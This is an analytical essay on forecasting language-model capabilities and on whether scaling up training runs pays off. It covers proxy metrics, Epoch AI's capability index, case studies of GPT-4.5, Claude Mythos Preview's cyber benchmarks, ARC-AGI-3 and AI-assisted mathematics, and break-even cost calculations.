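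A score of zero on a problem does not show how close the model came to solving it. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, had models read an expert's solution instead of writing their own. At each token, the researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to the expert's choice, the rank of that choice, and the uncertainty of the model's prediction. A model that cannot solve the problem may still assign a high probability to the expert's next step when given the earlier ones.

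Patel and colleagues combined these measurements to rank 18 reasoning models on six difficult benchmarks. On tests they had held back, the average rank correlation with the true scores was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text. The weaker result for web-text loss fits the finding by Mayilvahanan's group that the link between general loss and test performance depends on the training data, since the 18 models came from six families. Ranking finished models is easier than forecasting new ones, but Patel's group also used earlier checkpoints to predict accuracy later in a training run. Their error over an 18-fold increase in compute was about half that of other methods.

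Nanda and colleagues could measure the progress of an ability only after they worked out how the finished network did the task. If researchers already know the mechanism, they can watch for it in new runs. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, did this for induction heads, which need an earlier head to pass on information about the previous token. In 30 small transformers with identical settings but different seeds, the time the earlier head formed predicted when the ability would appear, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The warning typically came about 15% of the training run in advance.

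Howe then tried an artificial language in which information about the previous token was useful for its own sake. The earlier head formed in all ten runs that had been blocked from gaining the ability, so the warning was false every time. Combining this warning sign with other evidence of the mechanism removed the false alarms. This is a promising way to forecast timing within a run, but it requires knowing how the ability works, which researchers rarely know for the abilities a frontier developer cares about.

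Reinforcement learning, which takes up a growing share of developers' compute, adds another difficulty. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) compares ways of predicting the rest of a training curve from its beginning. For pre-training and fine-tuning, a fitted power law did much better than assuming the curve would stay at its last observed value. For reinforcement learning, the improvement was too small to distinguish from zero.

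### What can be forecast, and how far ahead

| Quantity | Compute of the models used, relative to the target | Result | Forecast made before the result was known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's loss on code | At most 1/10,000 | Accurate | Yes |
| Loss of the largest Delphi model | 1/300 | Within 0.2% | Yes |
| GPT-4's pass rates on problems small models sometimes solved | At most 1/1,000 | Accurate except on the easiest group | Yes |
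| Largest Delphi model's GSM8K score, using hints | At most 1/1,000 | Within 3 points | No |
| Loss at which a prompted model starts to succeed | About 1/2 to 1/4 | Within 0.1 nats | No |

Forecasts extend furthest for loss and for tasks on which small models sometimes succeed. Giving small models hints may extend forecasts to tasks they almost always fail without help, but nobody in these trials used hints to predict a score that was still unknown. The later trials with published models also stop at about 10^23 FLOP, a third of GPT-3's training compute, so they are weak evidence about today's largest runs.

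All these methods require someone to choose the task first. A developer cannot fit a curve to an ability that nobody has thought to test. For example, nobody could have forecast GPT-3's ability to learn new tasks from examples this way before anyone had seen that ability. An old curve also may not hold after the developer changes the data or the later stages of training. If small models show no sign of an ability even with fine-tuning or hints, the flat curve could mean that the ability will appear in slightly larger models or that it will never appear.

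In those cases, only a larger run can settle the question, but it need not be the largest one. A developer could increase compute in steps and test each model before paying for the next. If each run used four times the compute of the last, which is how far ahead Snell's method could predict on MMLU, the earlier runs together would cost at most a third as much as the final one. If each run used twice the compute, which is closer to how far ahead the method could predict on CommonsenseQA, the earlier runs would cost nearly as much as the final one.

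## What the largest scale-ups delivered

Developers have kept scaling up training runs without waiting for better forecasts, so the models they released between 2020 and 2026 are a direct record of what scale-ups bring. These models are hard to compare because each new one differed from the last in its data, design and later training as well as its compute, and because most leading developers have kept their models' sizes secret since GPT-4.

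The research group Epoch AI estimates training compute from public information and grades each estimate by how confident it is. It also combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method, item response theory, comes from the design of exams. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses this version of it for a related maths index:

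chance of a right answer = σ(a(θ − b))

θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones, and σ is again an S-shaped curve. The scale is arbitrary: Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Under a formula like this every test has a steep stretch, so scores on one test can shoot up while overall ability rises steadily.

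The table lists the main scale-ups. Most of its multiples are based on Epoch AI's estimates, but the first is a rough figure from Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and the last is a guess based on price.

| Change | Compute multiple | What became possible | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 (2020) | Roughly 100 | Picking up tasks from a few examples; some arithmetic | More varied training text |
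| GPT-3 to GPT-4 (2023) | Nearly 70 | High marks on MMLU and other exams | Training on human feedback; an undisclosed design |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 (2025) | About 18 | The best index score so far without long reasoning | Two years of better data and methods |
| GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 (2025) | About 1/6 | Much better maths and coding | Reinforcement learning; more compute while answering |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Undisclosed; perhaps 5 times the size | Reliable attacks on known software flaws | Research advances that Anthropic keeps secret |

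Comparisons like these can refute claims about scale more easily than they can support them. If a model trained with little compute can do a task, the task did not need more. When only the largest model can do it, the reason may be its size or something else its developer changed. Even a refutation can mislead, because developers often train small models partly on the outputs of larger ones, in which case the small model depends on the larger one.

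### GPT-3 and GPT-4

GPT-4, which was trained with nearly 70 times GPT-3's compute, gives the best support for scale in this record. According to Epoch AI, it led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Well-funded rivals took that long to match it. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

Developers eventually matched the original GPT-4 with less compute. Google's Gemma 3, a 27-billion-parameter model released in March 2025, scored 131 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but Gemma 3 used about a ninth of the compute. Developers may have needed a training run of GPT-4's size to reach that level in 2023, but they no longer needed one two years later.

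### GPT-4.5, the larger run that disappointed

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, and many people thought the results were poor for such a large run. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he believes OpenAI found the model worse at coding than a smaller one Anthropic had released four months earlier, and that this was "a big disaster" from OpenAI's point of view.

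On the index, GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, about 11 points more than GPT-4. But OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, had come out ten weeks earlier and scored 142.7. Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from a Chinese company, scored 139.7 in January 2025 with less than a hundredth of GPT-4.5's compute.

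On the index, GPT-4.5 lies about two points above the straight line that Epoch AI fitted to the best non-reasoning models from GPT-4 onwards. This does not support the simplest explanation, which many headlines gave at the time, that pre-training had stopped producing gains. A modest improvement would also be consistent with the scaling laws. If the corrected Chinchilla exponents still hold at this size, 18 times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 40%. A developer could get that reduction and still disappoint customers who had hoped for a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took a compute multiple almost four times as large.

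A better explanation is that reasoning, a cheaper method, had overtaken pre-training. On the day GPT-4.5 came out, Epoch AI's line for reasoning models stood at about 144, six points above GPT-4.5. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, took this view, writing that pre-training "isn't dead" and would become worthwhile again once the easy gains from reasoning ran out.

The quality of the training methods may have mattered too. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, also came from a very large run with an unremarkable result. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that Grok 4 used 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP, more than seven times its estimate for GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored three points higher. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told Transformer that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force" its way to a result.

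Transformer also discusses a shortage of chips, which is a good explanation for why GPT-5 was not a hundred times larger than GPT-4. It doesn't explain why GPT-4.5 disappointed, since OpenAI did find the chips for that run. By You's estimate, OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and a run of 10^27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them for months. By one estimate OpenAI was using 44% of its compute to serve customers, so such a run would have taken around 70% of the rest.

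GPT-4.5 therefore counts against the claim that every big scale-up brings striking new abilities, but much less against the claim that scale-ups bring steady gains, because it improved about as much as earlier models had. The case for investing in larger training runs weakened because a developer could get a larger improvement for less money by training a much smaller model to reason.

DeepSeek's models show this most clearly, because the company built R1 by further training an existing model, DeepSeek-V3. By Epoch AI's estimates, the extra training added about 6% to the total compute, and the index score rose from 133.1 to 139.7. Non-reasoning models took about a year to improve that much. R1 also uses more compute on each answer, so the comparison is not equal, but the gain cannot have come from a larger pre-training run.

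### Faster progress with reasoning models

Epoch AI tested whether overall progress had sped up. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. It then compared how well each curve, fitted to early data, predicted the abilities of later models, mainly over the following six months.

Three of the four measures showed clear acceleration: the index, the maths index, and a measure from the evaluator METR. METR estimates how long a task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, a model can complete in half of its attempts. On all three measures, two separate straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. In a September 2026 update, Epoch AI put the rates at 14 index points a year for reasoning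 models and 6 for the rest.

Epoch AI is cautious about the cause because developers began using more reinforcement learning, letting models write out their reasoning, and spending more compute on each answer within the same few months. Nobody can separate these effects using released models alone. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not concentrated their reinforcement learning on tasks like that. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily miss a change.

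The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics. A program can check the answers in both, which makes them easy to use for reinforcement learning. Progress in work that is harder to check may have been slower.

The two kinds of model also come partly from different periods. In its September update, Epoch AI counted everything released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the slower line ends in February 2025. The faster line therefore also reflects any other changes after that date, such as in budgets, data or competition. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the index's acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. Either something else had begun to speed up progress, or the data cannot date the change that precisely.

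Whether this episode supports larger training runs depends on the kind of training. If Epoch AI's speculative estimate is right, GPT-5 scored 12 points more than GPT-4.5 with about a sixth of the compute, so the gain did not require the largest pre-training run. But reinforcement learning is also training, and spending on it grew quickly. By late 2025, Transformer reports, the cost of effective later training, which had been a cheaper way to improve models, was becoming comparable to that of pre-training. Epoch AI's researchers doubted that this growth could continue at the same rate for much more than a year.

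### Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and kept it from general release because of its skill at hacking. A programme called Project Glasswing let selected organisations use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports a "striking leap" over Claude Opus 4.6, released only two months earlier. The card describes the training data in general terms but does not give the number of parameters or the training compute.

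Outsiders have had to guess the size of Mythos Preview and the compute used to train it. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd notes that it costs about five times as much to use as Opus, and takes this as some evidence that it is about five times as large. The high price might also reflect scarce chips or a lack of competitors. Even if the size estimate is right, training compute also depends on the number of training tokens. By the 6ND rule, which multiplies parameters by tokens, a model five times as large would take five times the compute if Anthropic used the same number of tokens, and 25 times if the tokens grew in proportion.

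Anthropic measured Mythos Preview's improvement with its own version of Epoch AI's index. This version draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so outsiders cannot reproduce the scores. The best scores among eight earlier Anthropic models, up to Opus 4.6, had followed a trend of about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that trend, which put it roughly five months ahead.

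Nine days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which scored about 1.0 point above the same line. That put it less than a month ahead, within the normal scatter. This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison in the public record, because the same company released both models within a month and both were scored on the same index. If faster research had improved everything Anthropic built that spring, Opus 4.7 should also have scored well above the line.

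The obvious difference is size. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of the later model, Zvi attributes Mythos Preview's lead to its ability to use its extra size. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and concluded instead that the gains it could identify came from human research done without much help from AI. It calls this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it can least substantiate in public, because the details are secret.

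Both accounts may be true. An advance that makes a very large run work well would help Mythos Preview and do little for a smaller model. Anthropic might also have built Opus 4.7 on an older base that lacked the advance, in which case size could have had little to do with the difference. The two scores are consistent with all these possibilities, but they make it less likely that AI tools had already sped up all of Anthropic's research.

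Anthropic had its own reasons for doubting that explanation. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but the company thinks this would make research overall less than twice as fast, since testing ideas also takes compute. The models available while Mythos Preview was being built were weaker. Several early reports that Mythos Preview had made a major discovery on its own proved overstated when colleagues looked into them.

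The leap is uncertain. Anthropic compared the slope of its index before and after a breakpoint, and the later slope was 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on which of three models was used as the breakpoint. With the latest breakpoint, the new slope depends almost entirely on the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview two months later, that slope would have been half as steep. Few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model well, so its error bars are wide.

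Whether Anthropic's figure looks like a break from the trend also depends on whose trend one uses. According to Todd, outside estimates convert the figure to about 161 on the public index, perhaps a little less. The line that Epoch AI fitted to the best reasoning models from all companies was at about 159.5 on that date, and 161 is well within its normal scatter. Opus 4.6 had been about two points below the line. So Anthropic may partly have been catching up, and its apparent break from its own trend is close to ordinary progress for the industry. This is not an independent check, though, because the conversion starts from Anthropic's own results.

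Todd lists four explanations for the leap: a fluke, an unusually large increase in training compute, general skills that make long tasks suddenly easier, and AI speeding up research. He finds the first two most plausible. If the increase in compute explains the leap, the gain is real, but a company cannot repeat it every two months.

Later releases narrowed this advantage within months. Anthropic (2026) concluded in May that Claude Opus 4.8 did not exceed Mythos Preview's capabilities. In June the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, for general use. Claude Opus 5 followed in July, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model rates it as no more capable overall than Fable 5. Epoch AI scored Opus 5 only slightly below Fable 5 on the public index, at 161.6 against 162.5. If the Opus models are indeed much smaller, other improvements matched nearly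 all the benefit of the extra size in less than four months. Anthropic may have used its larger models to train the smaller ones, in which case the large run contributed to that improvement.

### Exploiting flaws and finding them

The case that Mythos Preview brought something new rests mainly on its hacking ability. A hacker has to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit, which is code or input that takes advantage of the flaw. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats these two skills separately.

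To compare models on exploits, Epoch AI combined about 15 security benchmarks into an index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released two weeks later, was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had called the two models equal, which Epoch AI attributes partly to confusion between two versions of Mythos Preview. An early checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5, but the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger.

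A model normally keeps the same number of parameters from one checkpoint to the next, so the difference between those two versions must have come from further training. Much of the lead over GPT-5.5 therefore came after the model had reached its full size. A large model may gain more from such training than a small one, but nobody outside Anthropic can test that.

Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 and the later Mythos Preview on crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser, asking each model for an exploit that could run arbitrary code. The test left out some of the browser's defences. Opus 4.6 succeeded in about 1% of attempts and Mythos Preview in about 72%. By Wei's definition, an ability barely present in the earlier model was clearly present in the later one.

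The 250 attempts were not independent, however. Nearly every success used the same two bugs, so the score depended largely on whether a model could turn those two into a working attack. With both removed, Mythos Preview still did better than the others. Across the two versions of the test, it could use four bugs, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, unreliably. That advance from one bug to four describes the change better than the rise from 1% to 72%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model, did better than before once the two bugs were removed. Anthropic suspects it had been spotting them and then wasting its attempts on attacks it could not finish.

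The gain was smaller on CyberGym, a broader benchmark of 1,507 tasks in which a model must reproduce a known flaw from a description. Opus 4.6 scored 67% and Mythos Preview 83%.

Compute used during the attack also mattered. Outside testers found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated company network attack that would take an expert more than ten hours. Its results were still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could produce. It failed on a second network that simulated industrial equipment, though it might have succeeded with a higher limit.

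The gain in finding flaws is much less clear. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities reported across 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The startup AISLE says small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program whose maintainers had already used other AI tools.

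Mythos Preview partly supports the claim that scale-ups bring new abilities. One skill improved well beyond its trend, while a closely related one may hardly have changed. Opus 4.6 already had the improved skill to a slight degree, so a developer who had measured Opus 4.6's rare successes would have had some warning.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a test in which players must work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar game-like environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation (March 2026) introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3*, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. ARC Prize verified the result, as Zvi reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

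That run used a test set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard set-up the same model scored 70.3%, below the 79% scored by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. So nearly 30 points of the final score came from how testers connected the model to the games, with no change in its training. Comparing the 100% with the scores from March means comparing different models on different tests.

Even the rise to 70.3% does not require a jump in general ability. The best score on the public index was 158.6 in early March and had risen about 14 points by late 2026, to 173 according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7*, a page that compares that model with its rivals. If ARC-AGI-3 follows the S-shaped formula, and about 6 index points take a model from 25% to 75% on it, then 14 points would take a model from 1% to about 63%. The figure of 6 is invented, but the example shows how a test could go from almost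 impossible to mostly solved in eight months of fairly steady progress.

The index rose quickly over those months, but 173 was within the range of about 165 to 175 that Epoch AI had projected for late November, based on models released up to June. The leap on ARC-AGI-3 therefore came without any clear break in the overall trend.

OpenAI has not disclosed how large GPT-6.2 Astra is or how much compute it took to train, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the rise came from scale. Developers also had eight months to study the published test and train on similar games. An informative experiment would test several sizes of one model family on the standard set-up, all given the same later training. If only the largest scored well, scale would be a strong candidate for the cause.

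### Open problems in mathematics

Unlike a benchmark score, which can improve gradually, a conjecture stays open until someone fully proves or disproves it. This makes mathematics the clearest case in which the strict metric is also the one people care about. djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in 1992 to 2025 combined.

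The results include a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about prime numbers. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) overturned two assumptions that much of the theory of algorithms relied on. The paper simplifies and strengthens a proof that an internal Anthropic model produced. By djbinder's count, only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems were counterexamples, which are sometimes found by luck, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade.

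djbinder's list is better evidence than a collection of successes, because it also includes the 68 problems that did not fall. It does not show how many of those the companies tried, or how much they spent on each.

Steady improvement could still explain the wave, for the reason Sinha and colleagues gave about long tasks. If a proof takes 500 independent steps, raising the accuracy of each step from 99% to 99.9% lifts the chance of a complete proof from 0.7% to 61%.

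The same arithmetic shows how using more compute to answer a problem can substitute for a better model. If a model succeeds 0.7% of the time, 500 independent attempts give it about a 97% chance of producing at least one correct proof, which a program or a mathematician could then pick out. A company could therefore have solved some of these problems by giving an existing model far more attempts, without a larger training run. Real attempts are not fully independent, though, because a model that lacks the key idea will fail every time.

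These calculations explain why AI might suddenly solve one problem, but not why it solved so many within six months. Problems differ greatly in difficulty, so a slowly improving model should have solved them over several years. Either the models improved very quickly, or many famous problems turned out to be about equally hard for AI, or the companies began to work on them seriously at about the same time.

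Models were getting better at hard mathematics that year. On the most difficult tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems with answers that a computer can check, Epoch AI lists Opus 4.6 at 27% and Opus 4.7 at 32%. The best score by late 2026 was 100%. Mathematics is also the field where reinforcement learning works best, and Epoch AI had found faster progress there before any of these proofs appeared.

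Larger pre-training runs probably contributed to the proofs. A model has to know a great deal of mathematics to connect distant fields, and the theories of skill learning predict that models learn rarer skills in larger runs. But some of the proofs came from unreleased models, and nobody outside the companies knows how large those models are, how they were trained or how many attempts they made. The companies could find out how much scale mattered by giving their older and smaller models the same problems, with the same tools and budget for each attempt.

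## Whether the gains justify the cost and the danger

A jump in ability can be real and still cost more than it is worth. This hardly mattered in 2020, when GPT-3 cost perhaps $5 million to train. The largest runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and developers raise the money from investors who expect it back.

### What a large run costs

Leading developers rarely publish the cost of a run, so outsiders work it out from the compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use the formula

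cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. For pre-training on Nvidia's H800 chips, they assume a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, utilisation of 15% to 35%, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. At 35% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, a run the size of GPT-4.5, about 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, would take about 305 million chip-hours and cost about $610 million. At 15% and $3, it would cost $2.1 billion. OpenAI's cost was probably closer to the lower figure, since the H800 has slower memory and connections than the chips sold in America.

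Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 cost about $500 million in total, less than some people in the industry expected. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) cites a forecast by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that developers would spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year, and up to $10 billion within the next two years.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year. Cheaper computing explains most of the difference, because a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. If OpenAI's $500 million had also grown 3.5-fold a year, it would have reached about $6 billion in 2026. Nobody outside the company can check this, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI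 compute (yet)* (2026) says that data on the leading closed models have been scarce since early 2025.

The final run is also the smaller part of the bill. Before it starts, a developer tests ideas at several scales, generates artificial training data and trains models that it never releases. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their research spending when they sold shares to the public in January 2026, which let Denain and Wu compare them with OpenAI:

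| Company and period | Spending on research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The shares are rough estimates. About 40% of MiniMax's figure comes from one video model, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the company's video models, its share would be about 12%. The finding that final runs account for a minority of the spending seems more reliable than any of the three percentages.

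The share of the cost that goes on experiments also affects who gains from a large run. If most of the cost goes on finding out what works, a rival that learns the answer can build a similar model for much less. For this reason, Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend proportionally less on experiments. MiniMax fits that expectation, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. Z.ai does not clearly fit, and three companies are too few to show whether the expectation is right.

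Total investment in AI is far larger than any of these sums, but most of it does not pay for frontier training. Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. But the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before, for both research and answering customers' questions.

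OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's total has roughly tripled each year. OpenAI and Anthropic can outpace the industry only until they use most of its compute. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth after that would require total spending to more than double every year, even with better chips. From $1 trillion in 2027, spending that doubled every year would reach $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this could happen only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Developers may therefore have only a few more years to show that such rapid scaling pays for itself.

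### What investors' money shows

On 19 November 2026 Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering to date. The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that the company sold its shares at $83, which valued it at $1.5 trillion. The shares opened at $111.50, for a value of about $2 trillion, and closed at $97.17, for about $1.75 trillion.

These prices show that many investors believe in the company, but they are not evidence that large training runs have paid off. Investors buy a share of the whole business, including its products and customers, and can make money by selling to someone more optimistic. The company's market value also changed by hundreds of billions of dollars between noon and the close of trading, while the return on a training run did not change by that much.

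The belief also concerns revenue that Anthropic has not yet earned. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, calculated that to justify an earlier valuation of $965 billion, Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 and would have to keep 40% to 50% of it after the direct costs of serving customers. If the required revenue rises in proportion to the valuation, a valuation of $1.5 trillion would require about $540 billion to $700 billion.

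Actual revenue is better evidence. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic had $4.5 billion in revenue in 2025 and spent about $2.7 billion on compute to serve customers. The remaining $1.8 billion covered less than half of the $4.1 billion it spent on research compute. But research in one year produces models sold in the next. By May 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue was reportedly almost $45 billion. PitchBook inferred a margin of about 44% for that spring, which would leave nearly $20 billion a year, several times what Anthropic spent on research compute in 2025.

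That looks like an excellent return, with two reservations. Research costs are growing too, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the growth in Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold a year. The revenue also came from everything Anthropic did, including reinforcement learning, better products and long answers that use a lot of compute, and the accounts do not show what a somewhat smaller final run would have earned.

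### Diminishing returns

Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, argues that the scaling laws show predictable but poor returns. Charts of AI progress usually put compute on a logarithmic axis, where each step multiplies the amount by ten. A straight line on such a chart means that equal gains need ever larger increases in compute. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were each visibly better than the model before, but each took about 70 times as much compute, and people in most fields would expect a visible improvement from such a large increase.

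Ord makes the point sharper with the 2020 scaling law from Kaplan's group at OpenAI, in which loss falls as compute to the power 0.05. He defines accuracy, a, as 1 divided by the loss. Compute must then grow as

C = k · a^20

Doubling accuracy takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by about a factor of three each year, but Ord says this only lowers the constant k and leaves the exponent at 20.

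The power of 20 depends heavily on how one defines accuracy. Halving the loss from 6 to 3 doubles Ord's measure, but it raises the typical probability of the correct token twentyfold, from 0.25% to 5%. If one counts only the reducible loss, the corrected Chinchilla exponents give a power of about 5.6 instead of 20. Returns diminish steeply with either power, but a developer needs to know how value in dollars grows with compute, and neither power measures that.

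Ord accepts this, writing that the financial return might grow much faster than the technical measures, and that if the return grew faster than spending, a few companies would each invest as much as they could. Early believers in scaling saw that a big company could afford runs even thousands of times larger, and that these could be a good deal if they led to AI able to do much of the world's work. So his essay undermines the idea that scaling laws are themselves a reason to invest, but leaves open whether investing is wise.

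About a year before Ord's essay, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University had put diminishing returns in dollars. Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, took the programming results from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, assumed that GPT-4 cost $100 million, and extended the curve:

| Cost of training | Pass rate on programming problems |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 64% |
| $100 million | 74% |
| $1 billion | About 80% |
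| $1 trillion | 91% |

The best system at the time already scored 94.4% by using GPT-4 more cleverly, so Lohn concluded that ingenuity could achieve more than spending a trillion dollars. The comparison is inexact because OpenAI's measure averages logarithms, which gives lower figures than the ordinary score. But his broader point held up well, because reasoning models later outperformed GPT-4.5 with far less training compute.

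Lohn's other expectations were less accurate. He saw signs that growth in training compute was slowing. Epoch AI repeated the analysis in 2024 and also found a slowdown, but dated it to around 2018. The compute used to train the largest models had still grown about fourfold a year since then. Lohn also thought it plausible that OpenAI was not working on a GPT-5, which the company released in 2025.

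Lohn also thought customers might not want the largest models, because people downloaded the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA 25 times as often as the largest. He acknowledged that free downloads are weak evidence about people who need the best models, since those models were not available to download. By 2026 demand for frontier models was growing very rapidly, most of all for programming, the skill on which his curve had flattened.

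Lohn's curve could not have shown this, because it measured performance on short, self-contained problems. Going from 74% to 80% on these looks like a poor return on $900 million. Lohn acknowledged that small improvements might "unlock" complex tasks, and he called for research into which ones.

### Small gains and long tasks

The main reply to the argument from diminishing returns is that small gains in reliability compound over a long job. By the formula Sinha and colleagues use, a model that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of finishing a job of about 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right has the same chance of finishing a job of about 693.

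Few customers would accept a coin toss, though, and the job has to be much shorter if they want more certainty:

| Reliability per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 10 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 | 100 |

Each extra nine of per-step reliability still makes the achievable job ten times longer, so the argument holds. But a customer who needs 99% success can only use the model for jobs about one-seventieth as long as the 50% figure suggests.

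The calculation also leaves out the compute needed for the extra reliability. If the error rate per step fell only as fast as the reducible loss, cutting errors to a tenth would take about 400,000 times the compute, using the corrected exponents. The model could then complete jobs ten times as long, which would be a very poor return if customers paid in proportion to length.

Before reasoning models arrived, the length of programming task that the best models could complete doubled every seven months on METR's measure, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. This nearly kept pace with training costs, which grew about 3.5-fold a year. Task length has grown faster since then. Much of this progress came from better methods and longer answers, so it supports spending on AI research in general more than spending on any one large training run.

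Longer answers also cost more money each time someone uses the model. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used a chart from METR to divide the cost of a task by the time a person would need for it. On this measure, GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, the same as a human software engineer. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at the limit of its ability, where it failed half the time. If that pattern continued, models would be too expensive to use for the longest tasks they could do.

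These figures are probably too high. METR estimated the prices of OpenAI's newer models from those of an older, expensive one. Ord's method also uses the spending limit for each task, which a model may reach only on the hardest tasks. Ord later wrote, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, that the data gave only weak evidence of a noisy trend. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) adds that the cost of reaching any level of ability falls fast, so a task that is too expensive for AI one year may soon be cheap.

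Reinforcement learning may also have diminishing returns. Ord (2025), in *How well does RL scale?*, argues that most of its benefit comes from letting models make good use of longer chains of reasoning. By Epoch AI's summary of his estimate, a developer would need 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more compute per answer. Epoch AI considers the data behind this thin. Ord expects developers to exhaust the easy gains from reasoning and go back to larger pre-training runs for some of their progress.

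### A break-even calculation

Suppose that a run costs c and has a probability p of producing a new ability worth v to the developer. On average it is worth doing if pv > c, or

p > c/v

Here v should include only what the developer gains beyond what it would have earned without the run. The figures in this table are invented. Each later row changes one thing from the first row.

| Case | Chance of a valuable new ability needed to break even |
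|---|---|
| The run costs $2 billion and the ability would be worth $10 billion | 20% |
| The run also has to pay for $4 billion of experiments | 60% |
| Rivals catch up quickly, which halves the value to $5 billion | 40% |
| Steady improvements are certain to earn $1.5 billion | 5% |
| The same money spent another way would earn a profit of $1 billion | 30% |

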